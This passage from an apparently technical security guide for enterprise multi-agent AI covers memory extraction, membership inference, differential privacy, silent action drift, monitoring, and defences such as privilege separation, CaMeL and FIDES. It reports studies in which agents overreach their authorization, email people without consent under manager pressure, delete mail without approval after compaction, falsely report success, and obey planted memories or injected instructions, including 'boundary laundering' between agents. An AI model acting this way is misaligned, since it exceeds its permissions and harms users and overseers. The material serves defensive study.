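An emphatic instruction to protect a secret can even increase leakage. In another experiment, Fairoze and colleagues told models to protect a secret number and then asked for unrelated lists of numbers. The models tended to leave the secret out of the lists, and a decoder based on their usual behavior could use the omission to infer its digits. With Claude Opus 4.6, the decoder got 5.4 percent of the digits right when the instruction was brief, which is no better than guessing, and 64.3 percent when it was long and forceful. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked regardless of the wording. The experiment tested short numbers that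 the prompt singled out for protection. Nobody has shown the same effect for a sentence in a personnel file, but a company that relies on a forceful instruction should at least test the agent with and without it.

#### Extracting the memory itself

Membership inference requires a candidate record to test, whereas an extraction attacker gets the agent to reveal memories whose content the attacker could not have guessed. In early extraction attacks, users questioned an agent whose memory held other people's conversations. Giving each user a separate memory stops these attacks, because a search started by one user can then return only that user's records.

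Isolating each user's memory does not stop a hostile tool from extracting it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Isolated but Exposed* that many agents automatically search their memory using whatever text has just arrived, including a tool's reply, and may include the results in the next tool call. A tool's supplier can therefore influence which memories the agent retrieves and where it sends them. In simulations with agents based on GPT-5 mini, the attack recovered 80 percent of the stored records when the tool had unlimited opportunities, and 47 percent when users triggered it 20 times. The attack broke no isolation rule, because the agent read only its own user's memory. If the harness searches memory only with the user's own request, a tool can no longer control what is retrieved, though it may still receive the results.

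### What the partition changes

Partitioning limits who can run the test. A customer who can talk only to the support agent cannot question the HR store unless the support agent can pass the question on. If an orchestrator relays free text to the HR agent and returns its reply, everyone who can reach the orchestrator can probe HR's records. Judging a store's exposure therefore means counting everyone whose questions can reach it by any route, and the map of influenced reach can be used to identify them.

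Partitioning does not weaken the membership signal for anyone who may query the store. A manager with legitimate access to the HR agent gets the same answers whether or not finance has a separate agent. In some ways a partition helps the attacker, who needs to know less about a record to learn something from finding it in a narrower store. Finding a colleague's name in a store that holds only disciplinary cases reveals that the colleague was involved in one, while finding it in a store of all company documents reveals nothing, because everyone's name appears there.

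An attacker can learn whether an employee has a file from an HR agent's replies, without any statistics. If the agent answers "I can't discuss that case" for employees who have a file and "I found nothing" for those who don't, one question is enough. The agent should give the same reply in both situations. This is easiest to guarantee if software checks the user's permission before the search runs, so that the agent has no search result to react to when the user lacks permission.

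The division also has to cover the model. If a company fine-tunes one model on documents from every domain and uses it for all four agents, the support agent's model has been trained on the HR files. Separate credentials and stores don't prevent membership inference in that case, because the evidence of which files were used is in the model itself. Documents from a sensitive domain should be used to fine-tune only that domain's model, or not be used for fine-tuning at all.

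### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits what any attack can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does so by adding randomness to a computation so that no single record changes the results much. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents*, apply the definition to an agent's answers. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible answers,

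P(answer in S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in S | D′) + δ.

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger privacy. To see what this does to membership inference, let D contain the candidate record and D′ lack it, and let S be all the answers that would lead the attacker to say "in". The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

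With ε = 1, a negligible δ and a false positive rate of 1 percent, no attack can have a true positive rate above about 2.7 percent. An attacker who initially put the probability of membership at 50 percent could raise it to at most 73 percent after a positive result, compared with 95 percent in the example above.

#### Adding up the losses

Privacy losses add up across answers. Ten answers that each have an ε of 0.1 can together have an ε of 1, so the company has to set a limit on the total ε for all users and stop answering when it is reached.

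The total privacy loss across domains depends on whether the same person appears in more than one. Suppose there are four stores, each person has a record in only one of them, and each domain's answers satisfy differential privacy for its own store. Removing someone's record then changes only one store, so an attacker who reads the answers from all four learns no more about that person than that store's guarantee allows. The guarantee for the whole system is therefore the largest of the four values of ε.

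Employees rarely have records in only one domain. Someone with a personnel file, a salary, a laptop account and an old support ticket has records in all four. If each domain has an ε of 1, the combined ε for an attacker who sees answers from all of them may be 4. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the limit on the attacker's true positive rate then rises from 2.7 to about 55 percent. A company that sets a separate budget for each domain could report an ε of 1 four times and miss this combined exposure. It needs one budget per person, shared by the domains.

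#### Where the guarantee fits

The random choice of words in a model's answers does not by itself provide useful privacy. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a score. Yang and Zhu show that if one record can change any score by at most Δ, an answer of L tokens at temperature T has

ε ≤ 2ΔL ÷ T.

Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. For an answer of 200 tokens at a temperature of 1, this formula guarantees an ε of 1 only if a record never moves a score by more than 0.0025. A record that the agent has just retrieved will probably move some scores by far more. A higher temperature lowers the bound but makes the answers more erratic.

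Differential privacy suits questions about groups, such as the average length of sick leave, and it can protect the records used in fine-tuning if the company adds noise during training. It cannot protect a lookup, such as an authorized manager's request for one employee's remaining leave, because a correct answer has to depend on that employee's record. For lookups, the company has to restrict who can make the request.

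### Plain disclosure is the more common leak

Membership inference takes patience and some skill, but agents also reveal confidential material to people who never tried to get it. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. "CI" stands for contextual integrity, the idea that a disclosure is acceptable only if it fits the roles of sender and recipient and the norms of the situation. In each of the 125 test tasks, none of which involves an attacker, an agent has to send a message to a manager, a subordinate, a colleague or an outsider. The agent searches simulated email, chats and meeting notes, and finds four items that the message needs and four that the recipient should not see.

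A violation is a task in which the agent discloses at least one sensitive item. Leakage is the share of sensitive items it discloses, and conveyance is the share of necessary items it passes on.

| Agent's model | Violation | Leakage | Conveyance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5, told to withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 9.0% | 81.0% |
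| GPT-5, told to reason about roles and each item | 22.1% | 9.0% | 84.9% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models, but it left out almost half of what the recipient needed. Among GPT-4.1's three sizes, the larger models did the task better but leaked more. Pressure from users made the results worse. When the user listed the sources to consult without removing the sensitive ones, GPT-5's violation rate nearly doubled, and it conveyed less of the necessary information.

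The workplaces were synthetic, and the language model that judged the results agreed with human judges 83 to 91 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced most of the tested models, so the exact rates may no longer hold. The rates also can't be compared directly with true positive rates, because they count tasks instead of records. Still, failures in at least one task in five, with nobody trying to cause them, are a reason to test for plain disclosure before spending money on statistical attacks. Membership inference is worth testing next in stores where the existence of a record is itself confidential.

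As Fu and colleagues increased the number of items of each type from one to 12, violations rose steadily and the agent conveyed less of what it should, so smaller retrievals may help with both problems. But the users in these tests were entitled to read everything their agents found. A partition that gives an HR manager's agent only HR data would not stop it from mentioning one employee's medical leave in a message to another employee.

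## Detecting silent action drift

A finance agent in silent action drift may stop checking suppliers' bank details and still pay every invoice without an error. Someone who reviewed only the payments would not notice the missing lookup.

Drift differs from ordinary model error because it is a change in behavior. An agent that skips the check on 2 percent of payments every month has a steady error rate, which the company can measure and decide whether to accept, but if the share rises to 5 percent, the agent has drifted. A refused call isn't drift, because the refusal leaves a record that someone can investigate. A prompt injection confined to one session causes the wrong action only while the hostile text is in the agent's context. Drift doesn't require such text, though an injection can cause it by planting something in the agent's memory.

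A change in actions can be an improvement, such as when a new model checks bank details more often. Monitoring therefore has to establish both that the actions changed and that the new ones are wrong.

| Cause | What might happen to the finance agent | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure or a long session | It skips the check after a manager complains about late payments | Early and late steps of the session |
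| Stale or poisoned memory | It relies on a stored note that a supplier is already verified | Runs with and without the memory |
| Changed model or prompt | The new version treats the check as optional | The same requests on both versions |
| Changed tools or data | The vendor lookup starts returning an old copy of the record | Tool versions, default settings and data |

### Pressure within a session

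Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a Hong Kong asset management firm with 415 invented contacts. The agent had to email a quarterly update to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main comparison, only 14 contacts met all three conditions. Without pressure, the agent filtered its search by all three conditions in each of ten runs. In other runs, a simulated manager complained that the agent was reaching too few people, but never allowed it to include anyone else.

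When the agent's standing instructions stated the conditions and the manager complained three times, the agent made at least one search that dropped a condition in all 15 runs. In 2 of those runs (13 percent), it went on to email people outside the authorized group. In the other 13, it retrieved ineligible people but did not write to them, so a log of queries would show the problem but a log of sent emails would not. At that rate, an auditor who checked five runs by reading only the sent emails would have about a 49 percent chance of finding nothing wrong.

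A query log gives earlier warning, but it doesn't measure completed harm. The company should report the two rates separately.

Vague instructions made the agent much more likely to act on its broad searches. In runs where the manager complained six times, the agent contacted people out of scope in 13 of 15 runs when the instructions said only that it helped with client communications and reporting, and in 4 of 15 when they stated the conditions. The paper's abstract compares the 13 with 2 of 15, which comes from the runs with three complaints. In the largest run, the agent emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable consent. Every email was well written and correct, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to object.

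The data determined which condition the agent dropped. With one set of contacts, it ignored the investor classification and respected consent. With another, in which ignoring the classification added few people, it dropped the consent condition in all 15 runs. A change in a company's records can therefore change an agent's behavior even if the model and instructions stay the same.

The firm is invented, and almost all the runs used one model, deepseek-chat. Voroshilov scored the results alone and has a commercial interest in governance advice. The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real firms.

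### Rules lost from long sessions

An agent can drift in a long session even if nobody puts pressure on it. When the context gets too long, many harnesses replace it with a summary written by a model, a step called compaction. The summary may leave out a rule that the agent has been following.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tested an agent that was cleaning up an inbox and had to get the user's approval before deleting anything. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of 100 afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had left out the rule. Repeating the rule in the next message reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

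*Governance Decay* (2026) also found that violations rose from zero to 30 percent after one compaction, averaged over several models. When researchers put the missing policy back into the summary for one model, violations fell from 60 percent to zero. Violations of an organization's own policies rose by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms that models learn in training. An organization's rule that two people must approve a large payment, for example, exists only in the context.

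The losses can accumulate over repeated compactions. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), about one of three rules was missing after the first compaction, and about two were missing after the tenth. Keeping the rules in a separate block that the harness never summarizes should prevent much of this loss. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that extracting and pinning the rules this way preserved most of them.

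### Overreach that a baseline would miss

Comparing an agent with its past behavior detects only changes, so it cannot detect an agent that has always overreached. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* measures overreach with 648 tasks in seven domains. Each task has a sufficient method and a tempting shortcut that goes beyond what the task needs, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve a draft email. Nobody attacks the agent or tells it to take the shortcut.

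The study covered 25,207 runs from 13 models. The most capable models overreached in 43 to 61 percent of runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 57 percent. For 86 percent of the tasks analyzed, at least one run completed the task without overreaching, so the models usually had an alternative. The rates varied little across repeated runs, with a standard deviation below two percentage points, so overreaching is a stable tendency and not a change over time. A company should therefore check that past runs were acceptable before using them as its baseline.

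The researchers kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, so these rates do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work. The most common fault was gathering too much data, usually early or midway through a run, which is another reason to log queries.

A low rate of overreach can also mean that the agent does very little. For one model, a design that separates planning from execution cut the rate from 61 to 8 percent. But among the runs that stayed within bounds, the share that completed the task fell from 94 to 23 percent. The company should track completed work alongside wrong actions.

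### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested whether one agent picks up drift from another's work. Their main test is a stock-trading simulation. The standing instructions tell the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to favor the environment. The drift score at each step is

0.5 − 0.5 × (A − M) ÷ B,

where A is the money invested in line with the instructions, M is the money invested against them and B is the total budget. A score of 0 means that all the money follows the instructions, and 1 means that all of it goes against them.

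Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models showed almost no drift. The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a drifting GPT-4o-mini run and had it continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash now moved further from the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. In a longer test where the goal changed after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did.

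Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task. The trading tests used ten runs each with models since surpassed by newer ones, and the agent always chose between two opposed goals. Even so, replacing a drifting agent's model may not fix the problem if the new model reads the old one's history. A test that starts with an empty context would not reveal drift that carries over this way.

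### Stale and planted memories

Memory can change an agent's behavior long after the session that created it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two ways this can happen by accident. Systems that only add memories keep outdated facts, and when earlier facts were reversed, agents with such memories did worse than agents with none. Systems that condense memories may keep a claim but drop the limits on its use, which happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. For example, a supplier's remark that its invoices need no second check could be stored as a fact that appears to have the authority of company policy.

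An attacker can also plant a memory. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which a document leads the assistant to store a false statement about its user, such as a preference for sending exported files to a particular address. The document is absent from later sessions, and the stored statement looks like any other preference.

The researchers tested the effect of a planted memory by placing one in the context of agents built on six models. The agents took the attacker's intended action in 546 of 1,200 test sessions, or about 46 percent. They did so in 473 of the 600 sessions in which the user's request was related to the planted memory, but in only 73 of the 600 in which it was not.

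In the 546 sessions, the memory had already been stored and retrieved. Across all stages, Pulipaka and colleagues found that the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 percent of related agent requests, depending on the model. Most of that difference arose at the storage stage. The memory system stored the planted statement in 5.5 percent of attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 82.5 percent with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prompts telling models to reject such memories worked well for some models, but adaptive attacks weakened the protection. For Kimi-K2.6 with an optimized prompt, these attacks raised the storage rate from 2.5 to 37.5 percent.

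*From Storage to Steering* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no stored memory, harmless memories or poisoned ones. Only poisoned memories made the agents choose the wrong tool, and did so in nearly every trial. Telling the agent to correct itself had no lasting effect, because the poisoned entry was still in memory. A company that suspects drift can make the same comparison by rerunning the request with the memory emptied. If the correct action returns, memory is the likely cause.

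### Changed models

Companies that use a hosted model depend on the supplier to keep it the same, and a fixed version name may not guarantee that. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment on the version named gpt-4o-2024-08-06. The effect it measured averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers checked that the protocol and version name were identical and inferred from this one case that the model had changed silently.

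Two other papers also offer suggestive evidence of drift. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual test in which Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to write a database function. Its code passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper's suspected cause is a change in the supplier's infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain a single failure. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports large changes in OpenAI's chat models between August and October 2025 through the same API, but it tested conversations, not tool use.

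Announced updates can break individual cases even when they improve the average. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six benchmarks. No single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which previously correct answers would become wrong. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) found similar losses when newer models replaced older ones in an unchanged system for judging search results, and the number of losses depended partly on the prompt.

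None of these tests measured business actions such as payments. They are a reason to test an agent after every update, but a company can't use them to predict how often its own agents will drift. It should also test its agents after a tool update, because in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) a new default setting changed the effect of all 12 calls that were waiting for permission.

### A monitoring procedure

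Each domain agent needs a fixed set of test requests with known correct actions. For finance, one request could contain an invoice whose bank account differs from the vendor record, so the correct action is to stop and ask. The company runs the set every day and before every planned change, on a copy of the system whose tools record calls without making payments. Some requests should start with an empty context. Others should follow a long session with a compacted history and a copy of the agent's current memory, because tests with an empty context would miss drift caused by the session history or memory.

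The company should compare results request by request, since a better average can hide a new failure on an important request. It should also repeat each critical request. If the agent used to check the account every time and now checks it 80 percent of the time, 20 repetitions have a 99 percent chance of showing at least one omission. If it now checks 95 percent of the time, the chance is only 64 percent.

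#### Logging queries and actions

For live work, the log should include each query with its filters and the number of records returned, and each action with its arguments. It should also record the memories the agent read and the versions of its model, prompt and tools. The company then needs a list of required steps for each type of request, so that software can flag a payment made without a prior account check.

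Automatic detectors are a weaker substitute for that list. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reached accuracies of up to 98 percent on two sets of 4,275 and 894 labeled runs. But accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. If 2 percent of actions are wrong, a detector that never raises an alarm is 98 percent accurate.

Omissions are especially hard to detect because, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) explains, they barely change the shape of a run. The paper also cites a test in which language models judged whether agents had falsely reported success. No combination of five judges and five prompting strategies had an AUC above 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. Even a detector that notices a problem may not identify its cause. For example, the classifier in *LumiMAS* (2025) mistook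 deliberate manipulation for hallucination.

#### Pinning versions and checking for changes

The company should pin the model, prompt and tools to approved versions and keep dated copies of the agent's memory. For a hosted model, it can also check whether the supplier has changed anything. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that sends a one-token prompt and compares the probabilities of the one-token reply with earlier measurements. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning at little cost, but only some suppliers provide the probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also compares the first token of a reply with an earlier baseline. A detected change may not have affected the agent's actions, so the company should run the fixed tests to check.

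#### Comparing with a baseline

The baseline should consist of runs that someone has reviewed. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes 12 measures for comparing later runs with this baseline, including how often the agent uses each tool, the order of its calls, the values it passes and how often people intervene. The paper also projects that drift would cut task success from 87.3 to 50.6 percent. That projection comes from 847 simulated workflows in which Rath modeled the behavior of GPT-4 and Claude, so it cannot show whether real agents drift, how quickly they drift or whether the proposed remedies work.

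The list of measures is useful, but the single score that combines them could hide a serious change. The order of tool calls makes up only a twelfth of the score. If that measure fell from perfect stability to zero and the others did not change, a score of 0.94 would drop to about 0.86, still above the alarm threshold of 0.75. A finance team should therefore have a separate alarm for skipped account checks.

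#### Deciding when to roll back

The company should write the rollback rule in advance. For example, if the finance agent fails a critical test twice or its audited errors reach a set threshold, the company restores the last approved model, prompt, tools and memory. The agent loses permission to make payments until it passes the fixed tests again. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, the agent stays suspended until another model passes those tests.

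*Recursive Governance* proposes a stricter rule for model updates. The company must suspend the agent at once, discard the old baseline and build a new one before the agent returns to work, with no exceptions for the two highest risk tiers. This prevents the company from comparing a new model with an outdated baseline.

Rolling back the agent does not undo what it has already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026) separates drift where the agent only read data from drift where it changed something. Restarting from an earlier point may be enough after a mistaken search, though the agent may repeat the mistake if a poisoned document is still in its mailbox. A payment or deletion needs a separate repair, and the paper's design refers every case with such a change to a person as part of the response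 to the alert.

### How long detection takes

Small changes in live work take time to detect because wrong actions are rare. Suppose that the finance agent normally takes the wrong action 2 percent of the time, and the company wants to detect a rise to 5 percent. It accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The number of randomly chosen actions it must audit is approximately

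n = [(1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.05 × 0.95)) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)]² ≈ 190.

The values 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to the chosen chances of a false alarm and of detection. The company would raise the alarm at eight or more wrong actions among the 190. The formula slightly overstates the chance of detecting the rise, which is 74 percent under this rule when calculated exactly. It also assumes that the 2 percent baseline is known. If the company has to estimate the baseline from a second sample of the same size, each sample needs about 460 audited actions.

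Auditing 190 actions at 10 a day takes 19 days. In that time, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would make about 114 more mistakes than it would have at its old error rate.

Partitioning can delay detection if each domain monitors its agent separately. Suppose HR, finance, IT and support use the same model, and an update raises the error rate of all four agents from 2 to 5 percent. If the company pools their audits, it collects 40 a day and takes about 5 days to reach the 190 needed to detect the change, while a domain working alone, at 10 a day, takes 19 days.

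Pooling is slow to detect drift in a single agent because the combined error rate rises only from 2 to 2.75 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 2,400 audits, or 60 days. The company should therefore test each agent separately and all four together, using the same audits for both. Five tests produce more false alarms than one, so the company may need a stricter threshold for each, which would make detection somewhat slower.

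## Placing and enforcing the boundaries

A company can divide its agents by business domain, by trust in content, by user or tenant, and by task session. Business domains are the obvious choice because departments already have separate systems and managers, but a domain boundary does not stop an agent from reading a stranger's email and then sending that stranger the company's data.

### Four ways to divide

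| Dividing line | What it limits | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business domain | Which systems an agent can reach | One agent reads strangers' text and holds dangerous tools | Handoffs for requests that span domains |
| Trust in content | Whether an agent that reads strangers' text can act | The reader passes on false information | Tasks whose next step depends on the content |
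| User or tenant | Whose records an agent can reach | An attacker misuses that one user's access | Separate credentials and stores |
| Task session | How long a compromise lasts | Memory carries hostile text into the next session | Lost context and repeated setup |

Splitting tools by domain can leave the same agent able to both read outside text and act. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) divides the tools in each of AgentDojo's four office settings among two to four specialized agents under an orchestrator. The email agent reads, searches, sends and deletes mail. The transactions agent sends payments and reads the account history, which can contain text from strangers.

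With this split as the only defence outside the model, planted instructions succeeded in 36.1 percent of attempts against GPT-4.1, 24.6 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 percent against Claude Fable 5. None of 949 attempts succeeded against GPT-5.5, though the attacks were fixed and adaptive ones might do better. The average over five models was 12.9 percent. The study has no matching rates for undivided agents, so how much the split helped can't be determined. In ordinary work, the change in the share of tasks completed ranged from −4.1 to +5.2 percentage points and averaged about zero across models.

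Dividing a system by user limits whose records an agent can reach. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents users' permissions as a graph, with an arrow from user A to A's calendar but none from A to B's. The agent has its own permissions, so software has to check the user's as well, as the hotel system did with its signed token. This boundary keeps one customer's hostile message away from other customers' records, but it does little to protect an employee whose own agent reads the message, since the attacker may want that employee's mail, which the agent can reach.

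A session boundary limits how long an attacker keeps control. If each task starts with an empty context and a credential that expires when the task ends, a malicious instruction in an invoice the agent reads on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's work. An attacker can get around this by planting instructions in memory that persists between sessions, so a company that relies on session boundaries must also control what enters memory.

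The company can combine all four boundaries without building a separate agent for every combination. Separating users and sessions usually requires only different credentials and a fresh context. Separating reading from acting requires a second agent in each domain, so four domains could need eight agents. It makes sense to start with the domains that strangers can write to, which in the four-domain example means support and then finance.

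### A reader and an actor

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested a simple division by trust on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They took 22,899 attack emails from a public contest whose entrants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorized messages. A single agent running GPT-5 mini resisted 97.2 percent of them. They then tested three defences on the 649 that succeeded.

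The first defence split the agent into a reader, which opened the mail and could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the summary. The second kept a single agent with all its tools and made it convert each email into JSON with fields for the sender, subject, summary and action items. The third combined both methods.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
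|---|---:|---:|
| None | 649 | 100% |
| Structured output alone | 92 | 14.2% |
| Reader and actor | 2 | 0.3% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

The split accounts for nearly all the protection, and the difference between two successes and none is too small to show that the JSON format added anything. The comparison with no defence is also too favorable to all three, because Cheng and Tsao selected attacks that had succeeded once, and some might have failed on a second try against the same undefended agent.

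Even in the combined version, injected content got into 63.7 percent of the reader's summaries. A filter looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but in the experiment it only recorded matches and let every summary through. The actor therefore received the contaminated summaries but didn't act on the injected content, a result that depends on how GPT-5 mini responded to them. Removing the email tool guarantees only that the reader cannot send email, so the paper goes too far when it claims that the defence holds however convincing an injection is.

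Cheng and Tsao did not try adaptive attacks. An attacker who knew the design could write a request that any faithful summary would have to include, and the field for action items is a natural place for it. Cheng and Tsao also did not measure whether the two agents could still do useful work after the split.

### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The actor in the OpenClaw study still read text that came from the attacker's email. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, prevents this. A privileged model reads the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its value.

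Suppose an employee asks the finance agent to summarize the week's invoices and send the summary to her manager. The privileged model plans to fetch the invoices, have the quarantined model summarize them, and send the result to the manager. An instruction hidden in an invoice may corrupt the summary, but it can't add a recipient, because the privileged model chooses the recipients and never reads the instruction.

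CaMeL applies this pattern by setting its plan before it reads outside content. Its privileged model writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. Fixing the program in advance protects the choice of actions but doesn't stop data-flow attacks, such as a false account number on an invoice.

CaMeL therefore also uses provenance tracking, recording the sources of each piece of data so that restrictions still apply when the data is summarized or passed on in a message. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, every value carries a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the system checks the tool, its arguments and these records against a policy, and allows or denies the call. It could refuse any payment whose account number came from an invoice instead of the vendor record, but only if someone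 has written a policy for this.

#### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while keeping "comparable task performance". Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger drop in task performance when they used CaMeL in multi-agent systems. The table shows the share of tasks completed in AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks in which an orchestrator directs four specialist agents. The last column shows the results after adding a separate channel for data that passes between agents.

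| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with a data channel |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

CaMeL lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 also lost 13.4 points on the divided version of AgentDojo. No attack there had succeeded against GPT-5.5 without CaMeL, so for this model the test could measure only the performance loss from the defence, not any security benefit.

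Most failures occurred because the privileged model had to plan before it received any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result is unexpected, but CaMeL can follow only the branches in its program. In several runs, a specialist could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period, which the program then used. The software should compare the returned machine and dates with the request, because otherwise such a failure looks like a normal answer.

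#### Untrusted text that becomes an instruction

Running CaMeL in every agent does not fully protect a system if the agents exchange free text. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running CaMeL on GPT-5.2. The user asked the system to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The database contained planted instructions to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

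The database agent and the orchestrator handled the planted text as data, and their plans didn't change. The orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its instruction to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted text and added an email to the outside address. The researchers call this boundary laundering. They also prove that, in a hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted data source, at least one request will let untrusted data alter an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include tool outputs in the instructions they send to other agents.

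The remedy is to split each call between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's privileged model sees an instruction that contains no tool output, such as "send the provided content to the recipient". The content travels separately, and the receiving agent's program can use it without showing it to that model. In the AgentDojo tests, running CaMeL in each agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9 to 0.2 percent. The remaining successes were all cases of boundary laundering, and adding the separate channel reduced the rate to zero. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channel lowered the average score by another 3.2 points, but the results for individual models are too noisy to tell whether each one got worse.

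These tests used no policies on the data itself, so they don't show how well the system would stop a false account number. Untrusted data can still determine which of the planned branches the program takes. The guarantee also requires the interpreter to track every use of untrusted data, but CaMeL's interpreter can miss a value that depends on such data only through a branch.

### FIDES

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without seeing any results. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model see trusted results and choose its next step after each one. FIDES labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES puts that part in a variable and shows the model the rest. For example, the model might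 see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its text.

The labels combine by simple rules. Anything derived from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If one file is open to HR and finance, and another to finance and legal, only finance may read a summary of both:

{HR, finance} ∩ {finance, legal} = {finance}.

Before a tool call, software can check that the decision to make the call came from trusted data and that every recipient is allowed to read what the call sends. It can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a trusted recipient but allowing an untrusted message.

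Sometimes the model must learn something from untrusted content before it can choose its next step. If an employee asks the agent to schedule any meeting requested in her email, the model needs to know whether there is such a request. FIDES can have an isolated model read the email and answer only yes or no. An attacker may still cause an unwanted meeting, but a one-bit answer is too short to carry an instruction for a different action. A longer answer lets the attacker pass more information to the model, so the company has to decide how much information from untrusted text may influence each type of action.

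In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's scorer counted three successes, but Costa and colleagues inspected these and concluded that none was a real breach.

Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84.3 percent of tasks across the four settings, and FIDES with policy checks completed 50.0 percent. Most of the loss came from the model's difficulty with variables, since FIDES completed only 60.6 percent even without the checks. The ordinary agent, which hides nothing in variables, completed 41.9 percent with similar checks. So if a company needs rules this strict, hiding untrusted data lets the agent complete some tasks that the rules would otherwise block. Replacing GPT-4o, now an old model, with the reasoning model o1 raised the completion rate for travel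 tasks from 41 to 68 percent.

The loss also depends on the domain. In 44 percent of the banking tasks, the right sequence of actions depended on data the agent had not yet read, compared with 5 percent of the general office tasks. Many of the banking tasks asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is what FIDES is supposed to prevent. A finance department could lose more of its automated work than HR under the same rules. It could recover some by having software extract the amount and due date from invoices in a fixed format.

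### Bounded Agents

CaMeL and FIDES track data as it moves through a task. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents*, published in August 2026, instead limits what an agent may do, even if an attacker completely controls its model. An enforcement point between the agents and their tools checks every call against a signed record of the session's permissions and past actions.

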